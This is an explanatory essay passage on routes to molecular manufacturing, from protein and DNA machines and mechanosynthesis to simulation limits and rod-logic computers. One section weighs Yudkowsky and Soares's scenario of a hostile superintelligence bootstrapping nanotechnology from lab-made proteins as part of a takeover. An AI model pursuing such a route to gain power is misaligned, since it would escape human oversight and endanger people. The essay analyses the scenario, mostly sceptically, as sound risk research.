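DNA devices have gone further. In 2022, Pumm and colleagues built a DNA motor that turned in one direction, at up to 250 revolutions a minute, when they applied an alternating electric field. In 2018, Kopperger and colleagues attached a DNA arm 25 nanometres long to a DNA platform. They used electric fields to swing the arm to chosen positions within milliseconds, and it could carry molecules over tens of nanometres. Because one field steers every arm in the liquid at once, enormous numbers of arms could work in parallel,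 though they would all have to follow the same instructions.

Designed molecules can therefore move in controlled ways, most clearly when they are made of DNA. Baker wants to achieve more of this motion with proteins. DeepTech深科技's *AI正在重新设计生命，David Baker要用蛋白质造计算机和分子机器* (2026) ("AI is redesigning life, and David Baker wants to build computers and molecular machines from proteins") lists molecular machines as one of his two aims.

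### Holding and releasing

To guide a reaction, a protein has to hold a small molecule in a known position, which is difficult because small molecules offer so little surface to bind. In *Zero-shot design of drug-binding proteins via neural iterative selection-expansion*, Fry, Slaw and Polizzi (2026) designed proteins that bind drug molecules. Drugs are far more stable than the reactive molecules a factory would handle, but holding either kind poses a similar problem.

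Letting go is a separate problem, and a good grip makes it worse. Chemists describe grip by the dissociation constant, K<sub>D</sub>, the concentration at which half the binding sites are full. It equals the rate at which bound molecules leave divided by the rate at which free ones attach:

K<sub>D</sub> = k<sub>off</sub> / k<sub>on</sub>

The best RBX1 binder from the Claude models had a K<sub>D</sub> of 3.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> moles per litre. Proteins often bind each other at rates of 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> litres per mole per second. At those rates, this binder would stay attached for roughly 4 to 40 minutes on average. An assembly machine that waited that long after each step would be nearly useless.

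Molecular machines need to be able to release what they hold. In 2025, Broerman and colleagues described in *Nature* designed proteins that release a partner molecule when a second molecule binds. The second molecule forces the protein into a strained shape that no longer fits the partner, which then leaves up to 5,700 times faster. A further step would be to design a protein that can hold and release a highly reactive molecule without reacting with it.

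### Guided bond formation

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, so a designed enzyme is the nearest thing to a designed assembly tool. In 2025 Lauko and colleagues used RFdiffusion to design enzymes that split esters, a common type of molecule. The reaction takes several steps, and the enzyme has to suit each of them. Measurements of the enzymes' structures, which a binding test does not provide, matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres.

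In 2025, Listov and colleagues reported an enzyme for a different reaction, which breaks open a small ring of atoms. They built the enzyme from backbone fragments of natural proteins, not with a diffusion model. It works about 30 times a second, which is comparable to many natural enzymes but more than 30,000 times slower than the million operations a second that *Nanosystems* projects for each device. An early protein machine could be slow and still be useful, because a flask holds so many copies.

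Both of these enzymes break bonds, but designed enzymes can also form them. In 2010, Siegel and colleagues reported one that joins two molecules through two new carbon–carbon bonds, so designed proteins could guide bond formation before AlphaFold.

Enzymes generally don't direct reactions to a chosen location. Molecules drift into the enzyme's pocket, react, and drift out. Positional assembly would require a framework that holds the workpiece still, a moving part that carries the reactive molecule to one site, and a grip that opens after the bond has formed. In 2022 Snodin wrote that nobody had demonstrated positional assembly with large protein structures, and none of the protein results above changes that. Designers have made versions of the separate functions, but these projects did not combine them in a machine that bonds a molecule to a chosen site on a workpiece.

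DNA machines had come closer before Snodin wrote. In 2016, Meng and colleagues reported one that joins small building blocks into short chains in a programmed order. Each block hangs from a DNA strand, and the strands pair up one after another, so the machine controls which block comes next, as a ribosome does. But the DNA only brings the blocks near each other on flexible links, and thermal motion then brings them into contact. The machine does not steer a molecule to one of many identical sites on a solid part.

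Some devices called assemblers are not assemblers in Drexler's sense. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020), for example, describes a cluster of soap-like molecules that makes chains of repeating units without positioning anything.

### Stiffer materials

The last part of the route is the one that Jones doubts, and the formula for thermal jitter shows why it is needed. Picture an arm with a square cross-section of width w and a length L, fixed at one end. If its material has a stiffness E (engineers call this Young's modulus), the force needed to push the free end sideways by a given distance is

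k<sub>s</sub> = Ew⁴ / 4L³

Folded protein has a Young's modulus, E, of very roughly 3 billion pascals. An arm 5 nanometres wide and 20 long would then have a stiffness, k<sub>s</sub>, of about 0.06 newtons per metre. At room temperature its tip would wander by about 0.26 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Halving the length would make the arm eight times as stiff and reduce the wander to about 0.09 nanometres, which is still too much for very reliable placement. Diamond is more than 300 times as stiff as protein, so the tip of a diamond arm of the original size would wander by only about 0.014 nanometres.

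Protein machines can work around this by avoiding long arms. An enzyme holds both reacting molecules in one small pocket, so very little material lies between them. A first generation of protein tools could do the same and use short-range contact with the workpiece to line up each reaction. This approach would limit the reactions to places a fairly bulky protein can reach.

The intended solution is for protein machines to build parts from harder materials. There is some precedent in living things, where proteins help to form shells, bone and the glassy skeletons of tiny algae, though they do not place every atom in these materials. The protein projects described here also took place in water or similar solutions, while many of the reactions Drexler envisages for later generations need a vacuum. The intermediate materials would have to form in a liquid and then work outside it, and they are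 still mostly ideas. No designed protein machine has yet made a stiff, atomically precise part.

### What will set the pace

In his essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler says he thinks AI has removed the first obstacle on this route, but that a long chain of developments remains, from engineering systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He predicts that design will become the bottleneck again and that "AI will again set the pace".

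He also warns against giving the subject too much weight, and offers the essay as a "heads-up, not headline news". He sees AI as pivotal and physical technologies as secondary, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

The evidence from proteins supports him on the first obstacle. Designers who once had to test tens of thousands of binders now often need to test only tens, so better design can relieve a testing bottleneck as well as a design one. A complicated machine might benefit even more, because it could go wrong in many more ways.

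But the same projects show why others expect making and testing to limit progress. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) observes that major gains from AI have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because progress in biology depends on real laboratory work. In Anthropic's project, the agents finished a set of designs in a day or two, but laboratories then had to make each protein and measure its binding at several concentrations. One of the 16 targets clumped together during the tests, so 120 designs yielded no usable result, regardless of their quality.

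Testing a machine that places molecules would take more than a binding test, which has a simple result. Researchers would have to determine where each molecule went, and the trillions of machines in a liquid may be doing slightly different things. They would have to measure the structure of the product, find out which step failed, and change the design.

Data are another constraint. AlphaFold and RFdiffusion were trained on an archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent about half a century measuring. No comparable archive exists for moving protein machines or for the materials meant to replace protein. Molecular dynamics software, which Drexler writes can easily model the machinery, calculates the forces between atoms and is well suited to checking whether a gear will turn or a frame will bend. But standard versions don't let chemical bonds form or break, so they can't predict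 the reactions on which assembly depends. Predicting those reactions requires quantum calculations, and the calculations for CBN's carbon tool could not settle which of two bonds would break.

Design is likely to limit progress where researchers have good data and cheap tests, as they now do for binders. For the later steps they have neither, and experiments will probably be the limit until they do. AI can also help with experiments, by choosing more informative ones and running laboratory equipment. Axios reports that GPT-5 had begun to demonstrate useful laboratory work by December 2025. The remaining delay would then depend on how long it takes to make a protein in cells and measure it, and how many failed attempts come before a working machine.

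## Whether a superintelligent AI could develop nanotechnology quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about the dangers of AI for some twenty years, thinks a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could remove most of this delay. In a 2008 book chapter, he imagined one that designs proteins, has a laboratory make them, and uses them to form a crude molecular machine that builds better machines. He guessed that this might take a week from the time the AI could first solve protein folding. He assumed the AI would think a million times as fast as a person, so in a week it could do as much thinking as a person could in about 19,000 years.

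He used the example again in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do. He and Nate Soares give a longer version in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think the danger from AI depends on nanotechnology. The takeover story in the book doesn't rely on it, so a flaw in the nanotechnology argument would not refute their wider case.

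The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Molecular manufacturing is physically possible.
2. The main obstacle is that nobody has a workable design, including a series of steps for building the first system.
3. A superintelligence could find such a design mostly by thinking and simulating, with few experiments.
4. A superintelligence would think thousands of times as fast as people do.
5. It could therefore finish decades of human work in a very short time.

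The claim about thinking speed concerns AI rather than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares put AI's speed at 10,000 or more times that of humans. This premise affects the conclusion less than the others do, so it is simplest to grant it for the sake of argument.

### How much physics allows

The ribosome already shows that some atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Drexler does, that evolution missed much of what else is possible. They add that evolution rarely uses strong materials because molecules full of strong bonds would be harder to evolve. Mostly weak forces hold a protein in shape, so a random mutation often changes it slightly without ruining it. A molecule full of strong bonds would tolerate fewer changes.

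Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of the gap is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a diamond-like pressure vessel one micrometre across, which he calculated could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might fail, but argue that a thousand failed designs don't matter if one succeeds, just as centuries of unworkable flying machines did not make aeroplanes impossible.

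That reply works well for a broad goal but less well for a specific one. The difference came up in discussion of a 2023 critique by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. One commenter put the chance that a diamond-based, self-copying factory is possible at about 80 percent, while titotal put it between 0 and 10 percent. When they allowed any material, the commenter's estimate rose to 95 percent and titotal's was higher, but titotal meant only that something self-replicating and more impressive than a bacterium could exist. Such a thing might still be slow, fragile and limited in what it could make. The fast-development argument depends on machinery close to consequential APM, which is still supported only by calculations.

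### What stopped the diamond project

titotal's critique took aim at "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the self-replicating machines in his scenario. To chemists, diamondoids are small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Supporters of molecular manufacturing use the word more loosely, for stiff materials that resemble diamond. titotal looked for the research behind the phrase and found mainly the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Ralph Merkle had led since the early 2000s. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational.

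Philip Moriarty's team at Nottingham was the only experimental team that had joined. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months trying to work on diamond and got only a few blurry images. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare. The team switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth, though this is still some way from building a structure.

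Simulations of one tool gave conflicting results, and nobody had an experiment to show which was right. The tool was designed to press a pair of carbon atoms onto diamond. In one study, the pair bonded to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts, but pulling the tool away took about 5, and the carbon was more stable if it came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. When the researchers simulated the motion, a germanium version of the tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, reported that the germanium version worked every time.

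titotal concluded that this line of research was "fairly dead". That was a fair description in 2023, but it is now out of date. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the paper in which Barrera and colleagues introduced inverted-mode microscopy, and the germanium tool with which Cowie and colleagues placed carbon on silicon in 2026 is a relative of the one in the simulations. The inverted microscope also avoids the tip repairs that held up Moriarty's team.

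Some of the critique still stands. The new work is on silicon, and nobody has yet done the equivalent on diamond. Moriarty also told titotal that no one had used a scanning probe to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and no one has done so since.

This history partly supports the claim that the obstacle is mostly design. Swapping the tip and the surface was a clever idea that a superintelligence might have had very quickly. But the team then needed special equipment and hundreds of trials, and only experiments showed how badly the tool worked on bare silicon. A better designer would have needed fewer trials, and how many fewer depends largely on what simulation can do.

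### Why accurate simulation is expensive

Physicists have known the laws that govern chemical bonds since the 1920s, and a computer could in principle use them to predict any reaction. This is difficult because electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on where all the others are. A complete description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

Suppose a program divides space coarsely, with ten positions in each of three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and each additional electron multiplies the number of arrangements by 1,000. Two electrons have a million arrangements, and the 12 electrons of the carbon pair in CBN's tool have 10<sup>36</sup>, far more numbers than any computer could store.

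Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, or DFT, which tracks how densely electrons fill each region instead of following every arrangement. Its computing time typically grows as the cube of the number of electrons. Coupled cluster is more accurate, but the computing time for the version chemists often treat as their standard grows as the seventh power. If a calculation takes an hour by either method, the same calculation on a system ten times as large would take about six weeks with DFT and more than 1,100 years with coupled cluster. Both methods have faster variants, but these make further approximations.

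DFT is often wrong by around 0.1 electronvolts or more when it predicts the energy barrier to a reaction. The rate of a reaction depends on the barrier E as exp(−E/kT), so an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate nearly 50-fold at room temperature and by a factor of more than three million at 77 kelvin. The two bonds that competed in CBN's carbon experiment differed by only 0.06 electronvolts.

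Simulating moving atoms also takes many steps. Atoms vibrate so fast that the simulation has to advance by about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, at a time. If a factory performed a million operations per second, simulating one operation would take a billion steps. A program that ran a one-minute DFT calculation at each step would need about 1,900 years.

### What learned simulators have changed

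Machine learning has reduced the computation needed for much of this. Researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms and train a neural network to predict the energies and forces. The network estimates each atom's contribution from its near neighbours, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. It can run thousands of times faster than DFT. Unlike standard molecular dynamics software, it can also model bonds forming and breaking. Some networks trained mainly on crystals also work well on liquids and gases.

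A network of this kind can't be expected to be more accurate than the calculations it learned from. It is also least reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data, which probably include the strained, half-broken bonds between a tool and a workpiece. Developers can have the network flag uncertain cases, run compute-heavy calculations on them, and train it again with the results. But if those calculations are wrong too, only an experiment will reveal the mistake. Mechanosynthesis has records of only a few hundred reactions, far fewer than the number of protein structures in the archive AlphaFold learned from.

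A designer can avoid part of this problem by choosing reactions with a wide margin, meaning that the energy barrier to the unwanted reaction is much higher than the barrier to the wanted one. If the barriers differ by D and the reactions are otherwise alike, the unwanted reaction happens about exp(−D/kT) times as often. Keeping it to one in 10<sup>15</sup> at room temperature requires a D of about 0.9 electronvolts. A designer who accepted only reactions with a calculated margin of 1.2 electronvolts could therefore tolerate an error of 0.3 electronvolts. Rough simulation may be good enough if enough reactions have such wide margins, but Smalley worried that very few reactions are usable.

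The designer also has to think of every competing reaction, since a simulation covers only the reactions people include in it. A superintelligence would presumably overlook fewer reactions than people do, and it could check far more candidates, so better thinking may help most here.

### What thought cannot supply

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a much smarter mind could learn from much less evidence. In theory, one bit of information can eliminate at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so picking out one explanation from a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits. A single microscope image can hold many thousands of bits, so scientists probably learn far less from their data than they theoretically could.

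However, the bits have to be relevant to the question. The laws of quantum mechanics are known, so more computation can in principle replace an experiment that only tests what they imply. But a person or machine still has to check whether a stray oxygen atom is beside the build site, or whether a supplier's chemicals contain an impurity, because no computation can reveal these things. titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, expects much of the effort in such a project to go into finding out what went wrong with the last experiment.

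In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of how much can be learned by thinking. He published general relativity years before the eclipse measurements of 1919, but careful physicists had good reason to accept it without waiting for them, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

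This is a good example of data that people already had but had not fully used. The example is less helpful for engineering, where a single wrong guess among many can stop a machine from working. Suppose a plan has 20 new steps and the designer is 90 percent sure of each. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has only about a 12 percent chance of working on the first try. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to 82 percent. Building the first molecular factory would surely take many more than 20 new steps, so a superintelligence would need either extraordinary confidence in its predictions or tests along the way.

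People who have thought about this disagree widely. In one online exchange, a commenter asked whether 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers could design working nanotechnology if they had a billion years to think, a limited amount of computing and no useful experiments. The commenter guessed a 40 percent chance. The head of a company trying to build such technology answered that they would have no chance. Neither answer rests on much evidence, because nobody has seen a project of this kind succeed or fail.

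### A formula for the speed-up

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, and they illustrate the limit with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to and from a shop and one hour inside it. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

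The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that cannot be shortened, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. For the shopping trip, f is one third and s is 10. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/f.

Now take a research programme that would take people 30 years, with 20 percent of the time going to experiments that cannot be hurried. Those experiments take six years, so even an infinitely fast thinker could not finish sooner. The table gives the total time for this and some other values of f:

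| Share that cannot be hurried (f) | Other work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15.0 years |
| 20% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 5% | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, making it faster still saves little unless f is very small, so the dispute over how fast a superintelligence would think matters less than it seems to. The 30-year programme could be finished in one year only if f were below about 3.3 percent, and in a week, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, only if f were below about 0.06 percent.

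Under this formula, even some sceptics' estimates imply fast development. Someone who thinks AI could speed up nanotechnology by no more than a factor of ten is in effect putting f at around 10 percent, which would still cut 30 years to about three. All these times assume that people would need 30 years. If they would need 100, every entry in the table would more than triple.

### How to shorten the experiments

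An AI could change f. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software engineers, who test constantly because each test is cheap, with engineers who build space probes. Probe engineers get few chances, so they think harder beforehand and fit in as many instruments as they can. A very fast thinker would find every laboratory experiment slow, so it would plan its experiments the way probe engineers plan a mission.

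Running experiments in parallel would help most with tests that don't depend on each other. For example, qualifying a reaction for 1,000-step builds requires 5,500 attempts, which would take one automated microscope four days but ten of them less than half a day. Several designs for the same part could also go through testing together, though most would be discarded.

Faster instruments would shorten each test. Better equipment greatly sped up the end of the Human Genome Project, which its organisers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and improved methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. The example only partly supports their argument, because people had to develop the equipment first, and the whole project still took 13 years.

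Choosing experiments better would reduce the number needed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) says the choice should take into account an idea's plausibility, its cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Reduction in uncertainty can be measured in bits. On average, a test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit, while a test whose result the researcher is already 99 percent sure of yields about 0.08, so a researcher would need about twelve of the second kind to learn as much.

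Here is how these improvements might combine in the 30-year programme. The numbers are only illustrative:

| Change | Experiment time left | f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 20% |
| Run four years' worth of independent tests on ten instruments | 2.4 years | 8% |
| Make all the instruments twice as fast | 1.2 years | 4% |
| Choose experiments well enough to need half as many | 0.6 years | 2% |

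None of these changes requires anything exotic, and together they reduce six years to about seven months. If the AI thought 10,000 times faster, the rest of the work would add only about a day. This is the strongest argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion, and it shows that the six-year limit applies only to someone who keeps doing experiments the old way.

But some experiments have to wait for others. On the biomolecular route, nobody can test the third generation of machines until the second one works. If there were five generations and each took at least six months to make, test and correct, the programme would take at least two and a half years, however many laboratories worked on it. Greater intelligence would also do little to speed up some steps in each experiment, such as growing cells, purifying chemicals and cooling a microscope to a few degrees above absolute zero.

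The equipment itself takes time to build. According to titotal, an AI that relied on people in laboratories would move at their pace, and one that used a robotic laboratory would need people to build it first. titotal thought that building the laboratory alone could easily take more than a year. The commenter who had given the 80 percent estimate answered that people would only do the physical work for the AI, and that a million superintelligences with a whole country's cooperation might build such a laboratory in less than a year, or a few years at most. The commenter also guessed that the superintelligences would have about a 50 percent chance of inventing some powerful form of nanotechnology within a few years.

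The commenter also argued that nobody knows how much research the problem needs, even to within a factor of many thousands. Since a million superintelligences could do vastly more research than people have done so far, the commenter saw a fair chance that they could do enough. This argument is reasonable for thinking and computing, which grow with the number of AIs, but weaker for the longest chain of dependent experiments, because adding researchers doesn't make a single experiment finish sooner.

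Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that rapidly improving AI could bring technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. They also warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. They analyse a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software and can run most tests on a computer as soon as it has thought of them, but a rapid advance in AI would not by itself speed up chemistry.

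A week therefore looks far too short for anything like a molecular factory, unless the AI needed almost no experiments. A few years is much easier to defend, but only if stiff molecular machinery is possible, good reactions are not too rare, and many laboratories are available. The estimate would be more reliable if someone had measured f in a field like this one.

### Evidence from research with AI

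No study has yet directly measured how quickly a superintelligent AI could develop nanotechnology, but several from 2026 are relevant. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk.

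A growing backlog of untested ideas is evidence that testing has become the slower stage for many scientists. Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reported that AI was helping less in the laboratory. If someone who works 45 hours a week saves seven hours on the same work, the formula gives a speed-up of a little under 1.2.

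The survey can't show how large f is in chemistry or nanoscale engineering, because it covers many kinds of science, relies on scientists' self-reports, and concerns people using AI as an assistant. A growing backlog doesn't mean that fewer tests are getting done. If AI also helps scientists pick the best ideas from a longer list, they may learn more from each test.

How people use AI today probably explains part of the result. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing, which AI can already speed up, accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. They warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Google DeepMind expects the pressure on testing to increase. Its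 *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

There is also evidence that AI can get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed its own experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. *TasteVal* measured each model's efficiency by how much computing its experiments needed to match the best human attempt, so a model that needed half as much was twice as efficient.

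Twenty-four experts provided the human attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same ratio applied to the 30-year programme, the experiments would take 2.6 years instead of six.

That is a big assumption, because all eight problems were in AI research, where an experiment is a computer program. Such experiments can produce noisy results, but an AI can repeat them under the same conditions, and a failed one doesn't damage the equipment. The models can also learn from plenty of published research on machine learning. In atomic-scale chemistry, a bad choice can ruin a tip or a half-built structure, and the cause of a failure may not appear in any record. The result does show that AI can be better than good human researchers at choosing experiments.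 Researchers could now test whether that skill carries over to work with a microscope by giving an AI and a group of experts the same reaction to improve and the same number of attempts.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch proposes to test such claims by defining one technology precisely, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would take. The AIs needn't be superintelligent, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a molecular factory in a few years, smarter ones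 could too.

Epoch knew of only one public analysis of this kind, and it was about solar power. For molecular manufacturing, the most useful estimate would be the length of the longest chain of experiments in which each has to wait for the one before. Researchers could start by counting the rounds of testing behind each step that CBN and the protein designers have already completed, then estimate how many a better designer could have skipped.

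## Nanotechnology as a source of computing power, and which technology comes first

AI could speed up molecular manufacturing, which could in turn speed up AI by making computers far cheaper and more compact. *Nanosystems* devotes a chapter to mechanical versions of such computers, which use sliding rods instead of electric currents. Electronic versions would probably be faster, but rods are easier to analyse, which suits Drexler's method of calculating a lower limit on what a technology could do.

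### Computing with rods

Each rod is about one nanometre wide and has knobs along its length. Where two rods cross at right angles, a knob on one can block the other. The first rod's position represents 0 or 1 and determines whether the second rod can slide. Crossings like this can form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's benchmark processor has a million of these crossings and 10,000 one-bit registers, and would fit in a cube 0.4 micrometres wide. The table compares it with NVIDIA's B200, a chip used in many AI data centres, doing 16-bit arithmetic. The figures are rounded.

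| | Rod-logic processor (calculated) | NVIDIA B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 1 GHz | 2 GHz |
| Power | 60 billionths of a watt | 1,000 watts |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>9</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Operations per second per watt | 10<sup>16</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

The rods' advantage over a modern chip would be in size and energy use, with about 5,000 times as many operations per watt. They would not be faster, because signals in them travel at about the speed of sound in diamond, roughly 10,000 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light.

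Cooling would limit how densely the processors could be packed. *Nanosystems* estimates that 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre could be cooled, which would let processors fill only about a tenth of the volume. Even so, a cubic centimetre would perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, which matches the estimate in Open Philanthropy's list. Half a million B200s would be needed to match that speed, and they would use 500 megawatts.

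The comparison is rough, because a simple processor's instruction is not the same as a 16-bit multiplication. An AI chip uses its gates to form thousands of multipliers, and a rod-logic chip designed the same way might do much better than the benchmark. But AI also needs a lot of memory, and the benchmark's 10,000 registers hold little more than a kilobyte. *Nanomedicine* estimates that mechanical memory could store about 10<sup>7</sup> bits per cubic micrometre. At that density, a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would fit in a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, though moving the data to the processors would use additional energy.

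Comparing single gates gives a larger ratio. Kakama's personal research log, *Open notebook*, lists about 1,700 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10<sup>−21</sup> joules) per switching operation for a current "3 nm" chip process. Drexler's gates would use 0.013 zeptojoules, or about 130,000 times less. However, a B200 uses enough energy on each arithmetic operation for nearly 300,000 switches at Kakama's figure, far more than a multiplication needs. Either the figure is too low or most of the energy goes into wires, memory and other overheads, so comparing whole processors is safer.

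### The Landauer limit

Drexler's figure of 0.013 zeptojoules may look impossible, because there is a well-known minimum for the energy a computer must use to erase a bit. Physicists call it the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin this comes to about 2.9 zeptojoules, over 200 times what a rod-logic gate is supposed to use.

Drexler's register shows where the limit comes from. A small chamber is divided by a barrier, and a ball sits in one half to represent 0 or the other to represent 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, which lets the ball wander through the whole chamber, and then a rod pushes the ball into the half that means 0. This is like compressing a one-particle gas to half its volume, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work. The work becomes heat, and the register no longer holds any record of whether the bit was 0 or 1.

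The limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do much of its work without erasing any, an approach called reversible computing. In Drexler's design, the rods slide forward in sequence to compute a result. The machine stores the result, then pulls the rods back in reverse order. Because the inputs are still there, every rod returns to a known position, and springs recover most of the energy that moved it. *Nanomedicine* estimates that a conventional design might erase between 0.1 and 1 bits per gate in each cycle, while one that retracts its rods might erase fewer than one in 10,000.

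The remaining loss in the gates comes mainly from friction and similar effects, which shrink as the rods slow down. *Nanomedicine* cites Ralph Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction by at least another factor of 100, but would require a slower clock. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) proposes a different mechanism for reversible logic, in which bars turn on pivots.

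The benchmark processor still erases some bits. Its million gates use only about 13 billionths of a watt out of a total of 60, and most of the rest presumably goes into the registers. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, hardly affects today's chips because they use so much more. A B200 uses around ten million times the minimum needed to erase a 16-bit number per operation.

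Nobody has built a rod-logic gate at this scale, so the friction figures are the weakest part of the estimate. One critic has argued online that Drexler's figures imply so little drag that the noise in the rods would be only a few times the quantum minimum. Real machines are normally much noisier, and the critic expects the figures to be wrong by more than a factor of 100. If the gates used 100 times as much energy as Drexler calculated, the processor would still perform about 350 times as many operations per watt as a B200. If they used 10,000 times as much, most of the advantage would be gone.

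### Why computers might come early

A gram of benchmark processors would contain about 10<sup>13</sup> of them. At $1,000 per kilogram, the highest price that the definition of consequential APM allows, the gram would cost a dollar. Running it at full speed would take 600 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the processors after one minute. A B200, by contrast, sells for tens of thousands of dollars and uses less than $1,000 of electricity a year at the same rate. Molecular manufacturing would thus shift the main limit on computing from chips to power and cooling.

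Snodin thinks it very plausible that cheaper and better computers would bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also guesses, very tentatively, that this would happen before nanotechnology had its main effects on weapons.

The small size of processors supports his guess. A factory whose products cost $1 million per kilogram would be a thousand times too expensive for consequential APM, but it could still make a milligram of processors for a dollar, and that milligram would do the work of about 5,000 B200s. Few other products would be worth making at that price. However, processors need very accurate assembly. Each contains around five billion atoms, so a factory that made one error per trillion atoms would spoil about one processor in 200. At one error per billion, almost every processor would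 have several. Designers could route around some faults, as chip makers already do, but early factories would probably make too many.

Nanotechnology might improve computers before anyone builds a complete molecular factory. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato describe wires and logic gates that researchers have made by arranging atoms on silicon. They expect atomically precise methods to yield smaller, cheaper transistors with fewer errors, and argue that people concerned about AI risk have neglected technologies that could speed up AI by improving its hardware. But atom-by-atom methods are still far too slow to make transistors in bulk.

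### Bostrom's argument about order

If each technology can bring the other forward, it matters which one arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it would be better for superintelligence to come first, because it could help people develop defences against dangerous nanotechnology more quickly. This would shorten the period in which the weapons existed without the defences. Nanotechnology, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he added that humanity would have to survive the dangers of both technologies if nanotechnology came first, whereas superintelligence, if it arrived first, might remove the danger from nanotechnology.

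In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up as long as a situation lasts, like the risk of an asteroid impact. A step risk comes from a single transition and depends mostly on how well people handle it. In these terms, nanotechnology without good defences is largely a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is a step risk.

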